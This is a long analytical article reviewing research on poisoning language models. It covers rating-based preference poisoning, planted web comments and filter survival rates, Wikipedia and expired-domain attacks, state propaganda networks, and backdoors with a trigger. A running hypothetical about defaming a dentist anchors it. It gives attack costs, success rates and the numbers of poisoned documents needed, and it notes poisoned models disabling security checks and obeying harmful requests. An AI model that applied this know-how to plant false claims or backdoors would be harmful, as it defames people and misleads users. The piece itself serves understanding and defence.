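For the financial news, the team used four made-up headlines, about an Apple production failure, a 9 per cent fall in the S&P 500, an emergency interest-rate rise and a jump in US unemployment. Before any poisoning, the model chose the false version 34 per cent of the time, which the team attributes to small models' tendency to hallucinate. The headlines were also hard to judge, since Zephyr dates from 2023 and its training data could not have covered what would happen to the iPhone 17, the subject of the Apple headline. The rise to 80.7 per cent still shows that ratings had a large effect, but the model was uncertain to begin with.

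The team then varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary examples, with 240 training runs for each combination. According to the revised paper, the model chose the false news 73 per cent of the time with only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, and success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share.

The 73 per cent figure calls for some caution because the July 2025 version also gives it for 10,000 ordinary examples, but in a comparison that runs up to 1,000 poisoned ones, ten times as many. The two versions also give different settings for the 53 per cent code result. The first version reports it for a training set of 5,000 examples, 40 per cent of them poisoned, while the revised one reports it for the standard set of 2,000 with 10 per cent poisoned. The results may have coincided, or one version may describe the settings wrongly. The broader finding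 that extra ordinary data weakened the attack only moderately doesn't depend on the disputed figure. In the first version, 1,000 poisoned examples gave 85 per cent with 2,000 ordinary examples and 73 per cent with 10,000.

Ordinary ratings probably fail to cancel the attack because they are about other subjects. A thumbs-up on a pasta recipe doesn't teach the model that a headline about Apple is false. Ratings that directly contradict the attacker's could cancel it. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that when users disagree about two answers to the same prompt, a KTO update with equal weights favours the answer that the majority prefers. A celebrity might have enough admirers and indifferent users to outvote an attacker, but few people rate answers about a dentist like Ellvig, so her attacker could easily supply most of the ratings.

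The *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, also matters. Hilel and colleagues used 0.0001 for the forced-choice experiments, 20 times the rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues found best for KTO in all their setups, including ones that trained only a small add-on. A company that used a lower rate might see a smaller effect from the same 200 examples.

### What the models wrote in their own words

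Open-ended tests matter more for a planted claim, because a patient who asks a chatbot about Ellvig doesn't give it two statements to choose from. Most of these tests found no effect.

Hilel and colleagues trained models on sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with 10, 30 or 40 per cent of them poisoned. When asked about the animal or the news, the models answered as they had before the attack. The planted content appeared only in a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, where 16 per cent of the answers contained it.

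GPT-4o marked the open-ended answers. It gave each answer two scores from 0 to 1, one for stating the planted claim and one for subtler signs of influence, such as unexplained suspicion. The first score made up 70 per cent of the total and the second 30 per cent, and an answer needed a total of at least 0.4 to count as poisoned. An answer that only sounded hostile could reach 0.3 at most, so the tests could have missed a change in tone, which might matter to a dentist even if the model never mentioned a false conviction.

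The team also trained the models differently for the open-ended tests. To keep them from collapsing, it used a fifth of the earlier learning rate and went through the data three times instead of once. Because the two tests used different models, the gentler training may account for part of the gap in results. The need for gentler training also suggests that the higher rate could leave a model unable to write normally. A forced-choice test might not reveal this, because the model doesn't have to write anything.

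The arithmetic of preference tuning can also make an attack succeed in a forced choice but fail when the model answers freely. Suppose a model gives the false statement a probability of 0.010 and the true one 0.020, and tuning changes these to 0.008 and 0.002. The false statement is now four times as likely as the true one, so the model picks it in a forced choice. But the false statement is also less likely than before, and the model would almost never write it when answering freely. DPO's loss still falls, because the gap between the two rewards has moved in the attacker's direction.

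Insecure code was the exception. With only 200 poisoned examples, 60 per cent of the model's programs switched off a security check when connecting to a financial service. Hilel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily reinforce something a model can already do than teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. Unlike the animal, which was absent from the pretraining data, safe and unsafe versions of this code had probably both appeared there, so the ratings only had to change which version the model was more likely to produce.

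A fraud conviction for Ellvig resembles the animal case more than the code case. The model can write fluent sentences about fraud trials, but nothing leads it to connect one with her, so ratings alone would probably not make it mention the conviction when a patient asks who she is. If a patient has heard the rumour and asks whether it is true, the claim is already in the prompt and the model only has to accept or reject it. That is more like a forced choice, but the experiments did not test it.

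In the July 2025 version, the team wrote that the model would sometimes use planted knowledge "even in contexts very different from the initial user prompt". The open-ended results in the revised paper suggest that this claim is too strong for facts, though it fits the results for code. The team argues that enough poisoned ratings would eventually close the gap. The 16 per cent result is some evidence for this, but it comes from a single preliminary run in which the attacker supplied half of all the feedback.

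### A smaller effect under DPO

Hilel and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with DPO, again using 2,000 examples and 10 per cent poisoned pairs. They call the effects "comparable to KTO", but their forced-choice figures do not support this. They write that the model chose the poisoned statement in "11% relative to model prior to any fine tuning", which has at least three possible meanings. The model may have chosen it 11 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent. The rate may have risen by 11 percentage points, to about 16 per cent. Or it may have risen by 11 per cent of its old value, to less than 6 per cent. All three rates are far below the 51 and 65 per cent under KTO.

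The false claim also appeared in 5 per cent of open-ended answers under DPO, although KTO had produced no change with the same amount of data. There is no figure for the untrained model on the same test, so it is hard to tell how much of that 5 per cent came from the attack. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the attack isn't limited to KTO, but weak evidence that it works well with DPO.

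Two papers from October 2026 also report poisoning under DPO, with mixed results. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attempt to make models express a negative view of AI whenever a prompt touched on the subject, by poisoning ten per cent of the training pairs. The models learned to rank the hostile answers above the ordinary ones, but this carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. The paper's explanation, which matches the calculation above, is that DPO rewards a relative preference and doesn't directly make the poisoned answer likely.

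DPO can be easy to poison when the attacker prepares the pairs. *DPOison-VL* (2026) covers models that answer questions about images. With 8 per cent of the pairs poisoned, the small Qwen3-VL-2B model gave the attacker's chosen answer about 80, 67 and 98 per cent of the time on three tasks, and the attack still worked after five passes through the data. The model wrote these answers itself, so a weak result in one experiment doesn't show that DPO is safe.

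### Attacks with more control over the data

Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker could edit the rated data itself. An ordinary user can't do this, but an annotator or a contributor to a public dataset might be able to.

In *RLHFPoison* (2023), Wang, Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could change only the labels. Their method, RankPoison, reversed which answer counted as preferred in 5 per cent of existing pairs to make a model write longer answers. The poisoned model wrote a longer answer than the clean one to 73 per cent of test prompts, compared with 57 per cent when the researchers reversed suitable pairs at random. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. Reversing labels can strengthen a quality that many answers already have, such as length, but it can't introduce Ellvig's conviction unless an answer in the dataset already mentions it.

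In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker wrote the preferred answers. The attacker aimed to make a model mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, positively or negatively without any trigger. Poisoned pairs made up 1 to 5 per cent of the data. One of the two datasets took its preferences from Reddit votes, so members of the public had supplied the original ratings.

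The chatbot wrote 32 answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the chatbot trained on those. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 cases. Ten of the 12 positive campaigns got the name into at least 95 per cent of answers. Negative campaigns were harder, and in five of them the intended mentions stayed at or below 3 per cent. A false accusation of fraud is also negative, but it makes a specific factual claim, which is different from a hostile mention of a company.

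Baumgärtner and colleagues also considered an attacker who could poison only the reward model, which is closer to an attack through ratings. They estimated that such an attack would probably succeed only if the clean chatbot already produced the wanted mention more than 5.3 per cent of the time, which fits the *p*(1 − *p*) argument. At that rate, a set of 32 answers has about an 82 per cent chance of containing at least one such mention. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 3 per cent, and it would normally be lower still for a conviction that never happened.

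Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) made the widest comparison, testing 22 models in *PoisonBench*. They rewrote 3 per cent of the preferred answers in one dataset to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and added a trigger phrase to the prompts. Averaged over the four targets, the attack raised the rate of mentions by less than 1 to about 82 percentage points, depending on the model. Larger models weren't reliably safer. Trump was the only real person among the targets, and the attack only made models mention him, without planting a false statement about him.

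In the same study, the researchers varied the share of poisoned data between 0.01 and 5 per cent and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly linearly with that share. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, each extra percentage point of poisoned data roughly quadrupled the mentions. This growth can look harmless at first because a very low mention rate is still low after it quadruples.

Fu and colleagues also tried to damage general qualities of the models' answers by swapping better and worse answers in 5 per cent of another dataset. When the trigger was present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on their scale, depending on the model, while truthfulness fell by only 2 to 20. A model can be truthful about almost everything and still repeat one false claim about one person, so the smaller drop in truthfulness is only mildly reassuring.

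So far, no one appears to have directly replicated the ratings-only attack or published a detailed reply to it. Most related work from 2026 again considers attackers with more access. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), for example, considers an attacker who can reverse labels in a fixed dataset but can't add new pairs, and notes that these changes affect the finished model indirectly and in ways that are hard to predict. A useful replication would have the model write the text, as Hilel and colleagues did, and then ask a larger model open-ended questions about an invented person.

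## Planting a claim through public web pages

A user who can only rate answers has to wait for the model to write the accusation, but Ellvig's enemy can post it directly on the web, for example in a comment under a news story or a recipe. A crawler that copies the page may also copy the comment, though the developer's filters may remove it.

### From a comment box to a training set

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment would get through. Their method, HALFLIFE, calculates an *inclusion probability*, the chance that a text placed on the web ends up in a final training set. It is the product of three probabilities:

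P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured)

- P(injectable) is the chance that a crawled page carries comments.
- P(captured | injectable) is the chance that a comment on such a page survives when software reduces the page to plain text.
- P(not filtered | captured) is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters.

The team took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text in open training sets. It replaced the real comments in the archived pages with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and posted nothing on real sites. It then ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset.

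| Step | Share that passes | Left from 1,000,000 crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes simple rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filters together pass about 5.5 per cent of the pages that reach them. Multiplying the measured rates for all the steps, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, gives about 0.13 per cent, though the paper also gives 0.15 per cent in one place.

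None of these filters checks whether a statement is true. A page with a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the quality threshold. The filters apply to whole pages, so decent text around a short comment helps it pass. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 per cent of the time, not much more often than poisoned pages.

For the same reason, an attacker gains little from careful wording. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, telling it each time which versions had survived, but survival did not improve significantly. Some of the comments made false and damaging claims about public figures. This is the only part of the study that deals with defamation, and it measured whether the comments reached the training set, not whether a model learned them.

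### What 250 pages would take

Graf and colleagues use 250 poisoned pages as a target because earlier experiments planted backdoors with about that many. Planting a claim about a person may take a different number of pages. At a success rate of 0.13 per cent, getting 250 pages into the training set would take about 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts.

One person posting a comment every minute for eight hours a day would need more than a year to make the required attempts. HALFLIFE assumes that an attacker would use software, which could post much faster. But it doesn't account for spam filters, posting limits or moderators who delete comments, so the attacker could need many more attempts. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, about 23 per cent, let people post without an account. If those were the only usable pages, the inclusion probability would fall to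 about 0.03 per cent and the attacker would need about 820,000 attempts.

The estimate of 190,000 is too high in another respect, because it counts attempts on pages picked at random from the crawl, most of which have no comments. On pages that do, about 6,300 comments would be enough if they all stayed up until the crawler came. That is still a lot for someone with a grudge to post. Thousands of comments accusing the same dentist of fraud would also be easy to notice, and Ellvig could find many of them with an ordinary web search.

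An organised group could manage these numbers more easily. If each of the 45,000 members of r/poisonai, the Reddit group behind the rabies story, made four or five attempts, they would reach 190,000. But they would have to agree on a target, and few strangers have a reason to spend time on a dentist they have never heard of. A group is more likely to target a politician or a celebrity, though accurate text about such a person is already much more plentiful.

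These figures depend on one crawl and one set of filters. Large AI companies run their own crawlers and don't publish their filters, so their inclusion probabilities could be higher or lower. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce the risk by removing comments before filtering, or by treating text added to a page between two crawls as suspect.

### Why advertisements fail and rewritten claims survive

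Anyone with money can use advertising to place text on thousands of sites without asking their owners, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the 1,056,481 advertising slots they examined on Common Crawl pages. About 93 per cent of the slots were empty placeholders. A browser fills them by running a script when somebody opens the page, but Common Crawl saves the page without running scripts.

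A crawler that does run scripts would not help the advertiser much. When the team loaded 10,000 pages with scripts running, 76 per cent of the advertising units were separate documents embedded in the page, whose text the crawler could not read. Another 5.6 per cent contained readable text, but none of the text the team inspected came from an advertiser. The study left out sponsored articles, which a site's owner has to approve.

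Some developers have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test how this affects poisoned text, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase pages that had passed the filters. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent of the documents, while strings of random characters survived in only 1.2 per cent. A good paraphrase keeps a false claim because it is part of the text's meaning, but drops random characters because they look like errors.

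The rewriting also removed a backdoor's trigger string from about 93 per cent of documents. A planted claim needs no trigger, so rewriting protects Ellvig less than it protects against a backdoor. But if her enemy's comments survived at the same 65.3 per cent rate, rewriting would still lower the inclusion probability from 0.13 per cent to about 0.09 per cent.

### What the poisoned models preferred

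Graf and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model by pretraining models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They mixed texts into the training data that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. The *poisoning rate*, here the share of training tokens from these texts, was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent.

For each pair of companies, the team wrote 60 questions with answers favouring one side, using 40 for training and 20 for testing. The test compared the probability of an answer favouring the attacker's company with the probability of the same answer with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models gave the answer favouring the attacker's company a higher probability 51 to 57 per cent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poisoning added to this rate, before and after supervised fine-tuning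 (SFT) on clean data.

| Parameters | 0.001%, before SFT | 0.01%, before SFT | 0.1%, before SFT | 0.001%, after SFT | 0.01%, after SFT | 0.1%, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
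| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Poison formatted like a chat transcript shifted preferences by up to about 20 points before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the shift in the two largest models was only 1 to 3 points, which may be little more than noise with so few test questions. Poison written as plain text, which is closer to a real comment, left no shift in the largest model after fine-tuning. Other studies have found planted behaviour that lasts longer.

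Even the lowest poisoning rate requires a lot of text. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, and 0.001 per cent of that is 520,000 tokens. If each planted text took about 50 tokens, the training data contained about 10,000 of them, or 40 times the 250 pages in the cost estimate. Placing 10,000 through comments would take nearly 8 million attempts at the 0.13 per cent rate. The study shows that comments can get into a training set and that a large amount of similar text can shift a small model, but it doesn't show that 250 comments would be enough to shift one.

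Preferring a brand is also different from believing a claim about a person. An unpoisoned model has almost no preference between Citroën and Renault, so a small shift can change its choice, and the test was again a forced choice. On the other hand, the web is full of opinions about cars, while very little text about Ellvig competes with the accusation. The brand results don't show which of these differences matters more.

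### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Before anyone had studied comments, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two attacks on sources that developers were known to use.

One attack targets datasets of images and captions, which often list the images' web addresses instead of the images themselves. Each developer downloads the images separately. If a listed domain name has expired, whoever buys it can serve a different image to everyone who downloads the dataset later. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets, for $60 a year. They searched for signs that someone had already done this and found none.

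A dataset's publisher can prevent the substitution by including a digital fingerprint of each image, and six of the affected datasets now have them. But the check also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 2.9 million images from one older dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. The attack is less useful against text from Common Crawl, which stores the pages themselves, so buying a domain can't change a copy already in the archive.

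The other attack used Wikipedia. Training sets usually draw on complete copies of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia published twice a month on a predictable schedule. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a false edit made just before an article is copied stays in that copy permanently. From past edits and copying times, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English articles this way, and from about 1 to 25 per cent in other languages. They did not edit any articles themselves, and they acknowledged that blocks and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these numbers.

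Waiting before releasing each copy would help, because volunteers undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day. Ellvig, an otherwise unknown dentist, has no Wikipedia article to vandalise, and editors would probably delete a new one. Someone with a rarely read article is more exposed. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, which is one reason Graf and colleagues looked at the rest of the web.

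### The Pravda network and other campaigns

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is the largest known campaign that may be aimed at training data. The sites only republish posts from Russian state media, official sites and Telegram channels. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, a company in occupied Crimea. The European Union imposed sanctions on TigerWeb in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

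The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab also found links to the network's sites in Wikipedia articles in several languages (*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, 2025). Most of the links led to an early site about Crimea. A link can make a false sentence in Wikipedia look sourced, though it doesn't add the linked article's text to Wikipedia.

Other campaigns have targeted named people. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. According to InternetUA's summary of the investigation, the company planned Wikipedia-like sites that would carry false information about politicians and influence search engines and chatbots. One site was to contain misleading material about Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. At least three such sites went online before their hosting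 company blocked them. The company planned about 200,000 pages for Germany.

In another case, an advertising firm that received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts set up a website for a fake American think tank. Columbia Journalism Review recounts that the site published a hundred reports and more than half a million words in nine days, which *The Guardian* called an effort to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. Both cases are good evidence that organisations will pay to influence chatbots, but neither shows that a model learned anything from the pages.

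### Whether Pravda's effect comes from training

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) describes a NewsGuard test of ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network spread between April 2022 and February 2025. It reported that the chatbots repeated the stories 33 per cent of the time. The Decoder gives the full split as 33.5 per cent repeated, 48.2 per cent debunked and 18.2 per cent inconclusive. Many people cite the result as proof that Russia has poisoned training data, but Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data".

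*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit from the same spring, found a much smaller effect. Its researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

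The questions account for much of the difference. Five came from NewsGuard, five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and three concerned well-known falsehoods that the press had debunked. The NewsGuard questions produced 14 of the 34 citations, the obscure ones produced 20, and the well-known falsehoods produced none. The researchers conclude that the problem is *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and that the network had not successfully "groomed" the models. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false among those that repeated it.

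The audit makes a good case that ordinary users rarely see these falsehoods. It is a weaker argument against deliberate manipulation, because someone who floods the web can choose a subject that nobody else has covered, or invent one. The researchers expected successful grooming to affect answers to all kinds of questions. But a model trained on Pravda articles would also be most likely to repeat them where it had learned little else, so the concentration on obscure questions fits either explanation.

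Counting citations can't separate the two causes either. Running the questions again with web search off would have been a more direct test.

The dates provide better evidence. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl held only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024, so the chatbots that NewsGuard tested a few months later could have learned almost nothing from that site through Common Crawl. The same stories could have entered their training data in other languages, through a company's own crawler, or from the Russian outlets that Pravda copies. Even so, retrieval is the more likely explanation for most of the 33 per cent, especially for the stories from early 2025.

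Retrieval is also far easier to manipulate than training data. The 13-word attack mentioned earlier comes from *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026). In its simulations, changing the search preview of a single page got the attacker's chosen product or business into 38 to 51 per cent of AI research tools' reports when the search engine returned the altered preview. Planting a claim in training data through comments would take tens of thousands of attempts or more, and the result would be uncertain and months away.

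More recent audits also mostly concern retrieval. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers that five models gave about claims by a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's summary, about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims and 52 per cent rebutted them. Demos attributes the supportive answers to false pages planted for chatbots to retrieve. In July 2026, NPR tested models on stories that had first appeared since December 2025, probably too recently for most of the models to have learned them in training.

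None of this rules out an effect on later models. By November 2025, Common Crawl held about 40,000 pages from the English Pravda site. That is tiny compared with the roughly 2 billion items in each monthly release, but even if filters removed 95 per cent of the Pravda pages, 2,000 would remain. Those pages would cover many stories, so any one falsehood might appear on only a few of them.

DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned the Pravda articles, because most of them appeared after its test model's training data ended in December 2023. That model was Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. Given the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model did not reproduce text from Doppelgänger,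 another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of the campaign's sites.

DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. The RT result supports this for one widely copied article, but a model that can continue an article won't necessarily state its claims when asked. The Doppelgänger result is just as hard to interpret, because Meta may have filtered out the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising the wording. The model could also supply phone numbers and web addresses from certain companies' press releases when given the companies' names. That result is closer to Ellvig's situation, because it suggests that a large model can learn details about little-known businesses from publicity text.

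A study of Chinese state media provides stronger evidence of a training effect. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set, matched state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 24 per cent did. The team then further pretrained Llama 2 13B on such material. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons.

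No search was involved, so training must have caused the change. But the experiment measured favourable answers about governments and leaders, not whether the model repeated a particular falsehood. The additional training also came last and contained only state media, so the 6,400 documents faced less competition from other text than they would in a full pretraining set. The 24 per cent figure may matter more for Ellvig, because a few false pages could be a large share of the pages that mention her, even if they are a tiny share of the whole web.

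Accurate pages can also disappear from training sets. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, examined the English part of FineWeb, another open training set. Among its pages from state-owned or state-influenced media, the share from outlets without editorial independence rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The final jump happened mainly because independent publishers blocked crawlers. All of these outlets together supplied only 0.19 per cent of the English pages in 2025. But if Ellvig's local newspaper blocked crawlers while a gossip forum allowed them, a training set could include the rumour but not the correction.

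Some developers block known propaganda sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from the model's training data. This excludes the network's own pages but not copies on other sites, and sanctions lists would not cover a blog that makes false claims about a dentist.

### Groups that poison AI in protest

Other groups want to damage the AI models themselves. Nepenthes, an early tool for this, traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages. Site owners can also set it to feed them gibberish meant to poison models. Its developer built it after Facebook's crawler visited his site more than 30 million times, according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*.

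Poison Fountain, a more organised effort launched in January 2026, asks site owners to add links that deliver poisoned data to AI crawlers. Futurism reported an anonymous source's claim that the project's members work for major American AI companies. The source told The Register that the project was inspired by an October 2025 paper in which a small number of documents was enough to poison a model. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a growing movement that hoped to make future models less useful.

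Site owners have an advantage over people who post comments, because no moderator will delete their text. But gibberish is poorly suited to planting a claim. Quality filters exist partly to remove it, almost no random text survived Graf and colleagues' rewriting test, and it would teach a model nothing about a particular person. A group that wanted to harm someone like Ellvig would need to publish readable, believable sentences about her, and a chatbot with web search could repeat those long before any model was trained on them.

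## How many poisoned examples a claim needs

Graf and colleagues took their target of 250 poisoned pages from experiments with a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish. Planting a claim about a person could take fewer pages or far more, depending largely on what else the model learns about that person.

### Seventy-two poisoned models

Earlier researchers usually described an attack on pretraining by its poisoning rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, which was often 0.1 per cent. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1 per cent of that is 260 million tokens, more than most attackers could place on the web. If success depended on the rate, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

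Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well, which came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double their usual amount, making eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, training three models at each number with different random seeds.

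Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger string, then several hundred random tokens. To check whether a model had learned to write nonsense after the trigger, the team measured *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average penalty −ln *p* per token. A perplexity of 50 means each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely tokens. If adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the output was noticeably broken.

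The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest models learned the backdoor from the same number of documents as the smallest, despite training on over 20 times as much clean text.

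Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have made up for the extra clean text. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the fourfold difference in clean text between runs with half and double the usual data had little effect among models of the same size.

### Other backdoors, other counts

The number of poisoned examples needed is not always 250. Souly and colleagues also took Pythia 6.9B, an open model, from a checkpoint halfway through its training and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate between 0.1 and 5 per cent. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often, whatever the rate.

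How the examples were spread did make some difference. A model updates its parameters after each batch of text, and packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each one less effective. The team suspects that the model needs a certain number of separate updates. When whole batches of 1,024 examples were poisoned, the model needed about four batches, or some 4,000 examples. It needed about the same number whether the poisoning came early, halfway or near the end of training.

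Fine-tuning took far fewer. When the team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made it switch to German more than 80 per cent of the time. This held for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. A similar experiment taught Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the team fitted this curve to the results:

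success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β)

Here β is the number of poisoned examples and *n* is the size of the dataset. On this curve, growing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about three to the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit equally well, so the curve is better read as a description of their runs than as a general law.

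The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. The number of examples GPT-3.5 Turbo needed fell from 90 to 20 across a sixteenfold range of learning rates. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a sharper effect in one family of models. It compared 36 pairs of training runs that differed only in learning rate, and all 16 successful attacks came from the higher rate. An outsider who doesn't know a company's training settings therefore can't work out how many examples are needed, even for a backdoor that researchers have studied.

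Further training on clean text can also undo some of the effect. In Pythia models that had learned to switch languages almost every time, the backdoor slowly weakened over at least 1,700 more training steps without poison. The speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. In the Llama experiments, where the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean examples brought the success rate close to zero. An attacker whose documents come early in training may therefore need more of them.

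More complex behaviour may also need more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model with a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, about 600 times the rate that was enough to make a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish. At least one of 32 attempts triggered the backdoor in 0.2 per cent of tests right after pretraining, and in 22.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. This was a single run, but it suggests that a test right after pretraining can miss something the model has already partly learned.

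### Why the count can matter more than the rate

A recipe or a football report doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it barely changes what the model predicts after the trigger. A company can add a billion such documents without adding any examples in which the trigger is followed by something other than the planted text.

A simple calculation shows what would count as evidence against it. Suppose *k* documents complete a sentence with a false ending and *m* documents complete the same sentence with the true one. If the model gives the false ending probability *p* and the true one 1 − *p*, the total penalty is:

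−*k* ln *p* − *m* ln(1 − *p*)

This is smallest when *p* = *k*/(*k* + *m*), which does not depend on the size of the rest of the training set. With 250 false documents and no true ones, training keeps pushing *p* towards 1. With 250 of each, *p* settles at one half, and with 250 false and 24,750 true, it settles at 1 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the model trains long enough to reach the minimum. With only a few documents, it may not get close, which is probably why 100 documents failed in the gibberish experiment even though no other documents competed with them. An attacker therefore needs enough documents both to teach the model the false ending and to outweigh the documents that give the true one.

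Damage to a model's general quality, by contrast, depends on the poisoning rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted various shares of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity was roughly *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the poisoning rate and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. The rate matters because text meant to make a chatbot worse at everything competes with the whole dataset, whereas a false claim about Ellvig competes mainly with other text about Ellvig.

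### When other text gives the right answer

Souly and colleagues chose conditions that suited a backdoor. No clean text competed with the planted behaviour, and the model only had to produce nonsense rather than learn a claim. Replacing a fact that a model has already learned is a different task.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tried this with 52 well-established facts, such as the name of the object ice hockey players hit. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text containing only true and false versions of those facts. They wrote the text in several styles, including news, forum posts and encyclopedia entries.

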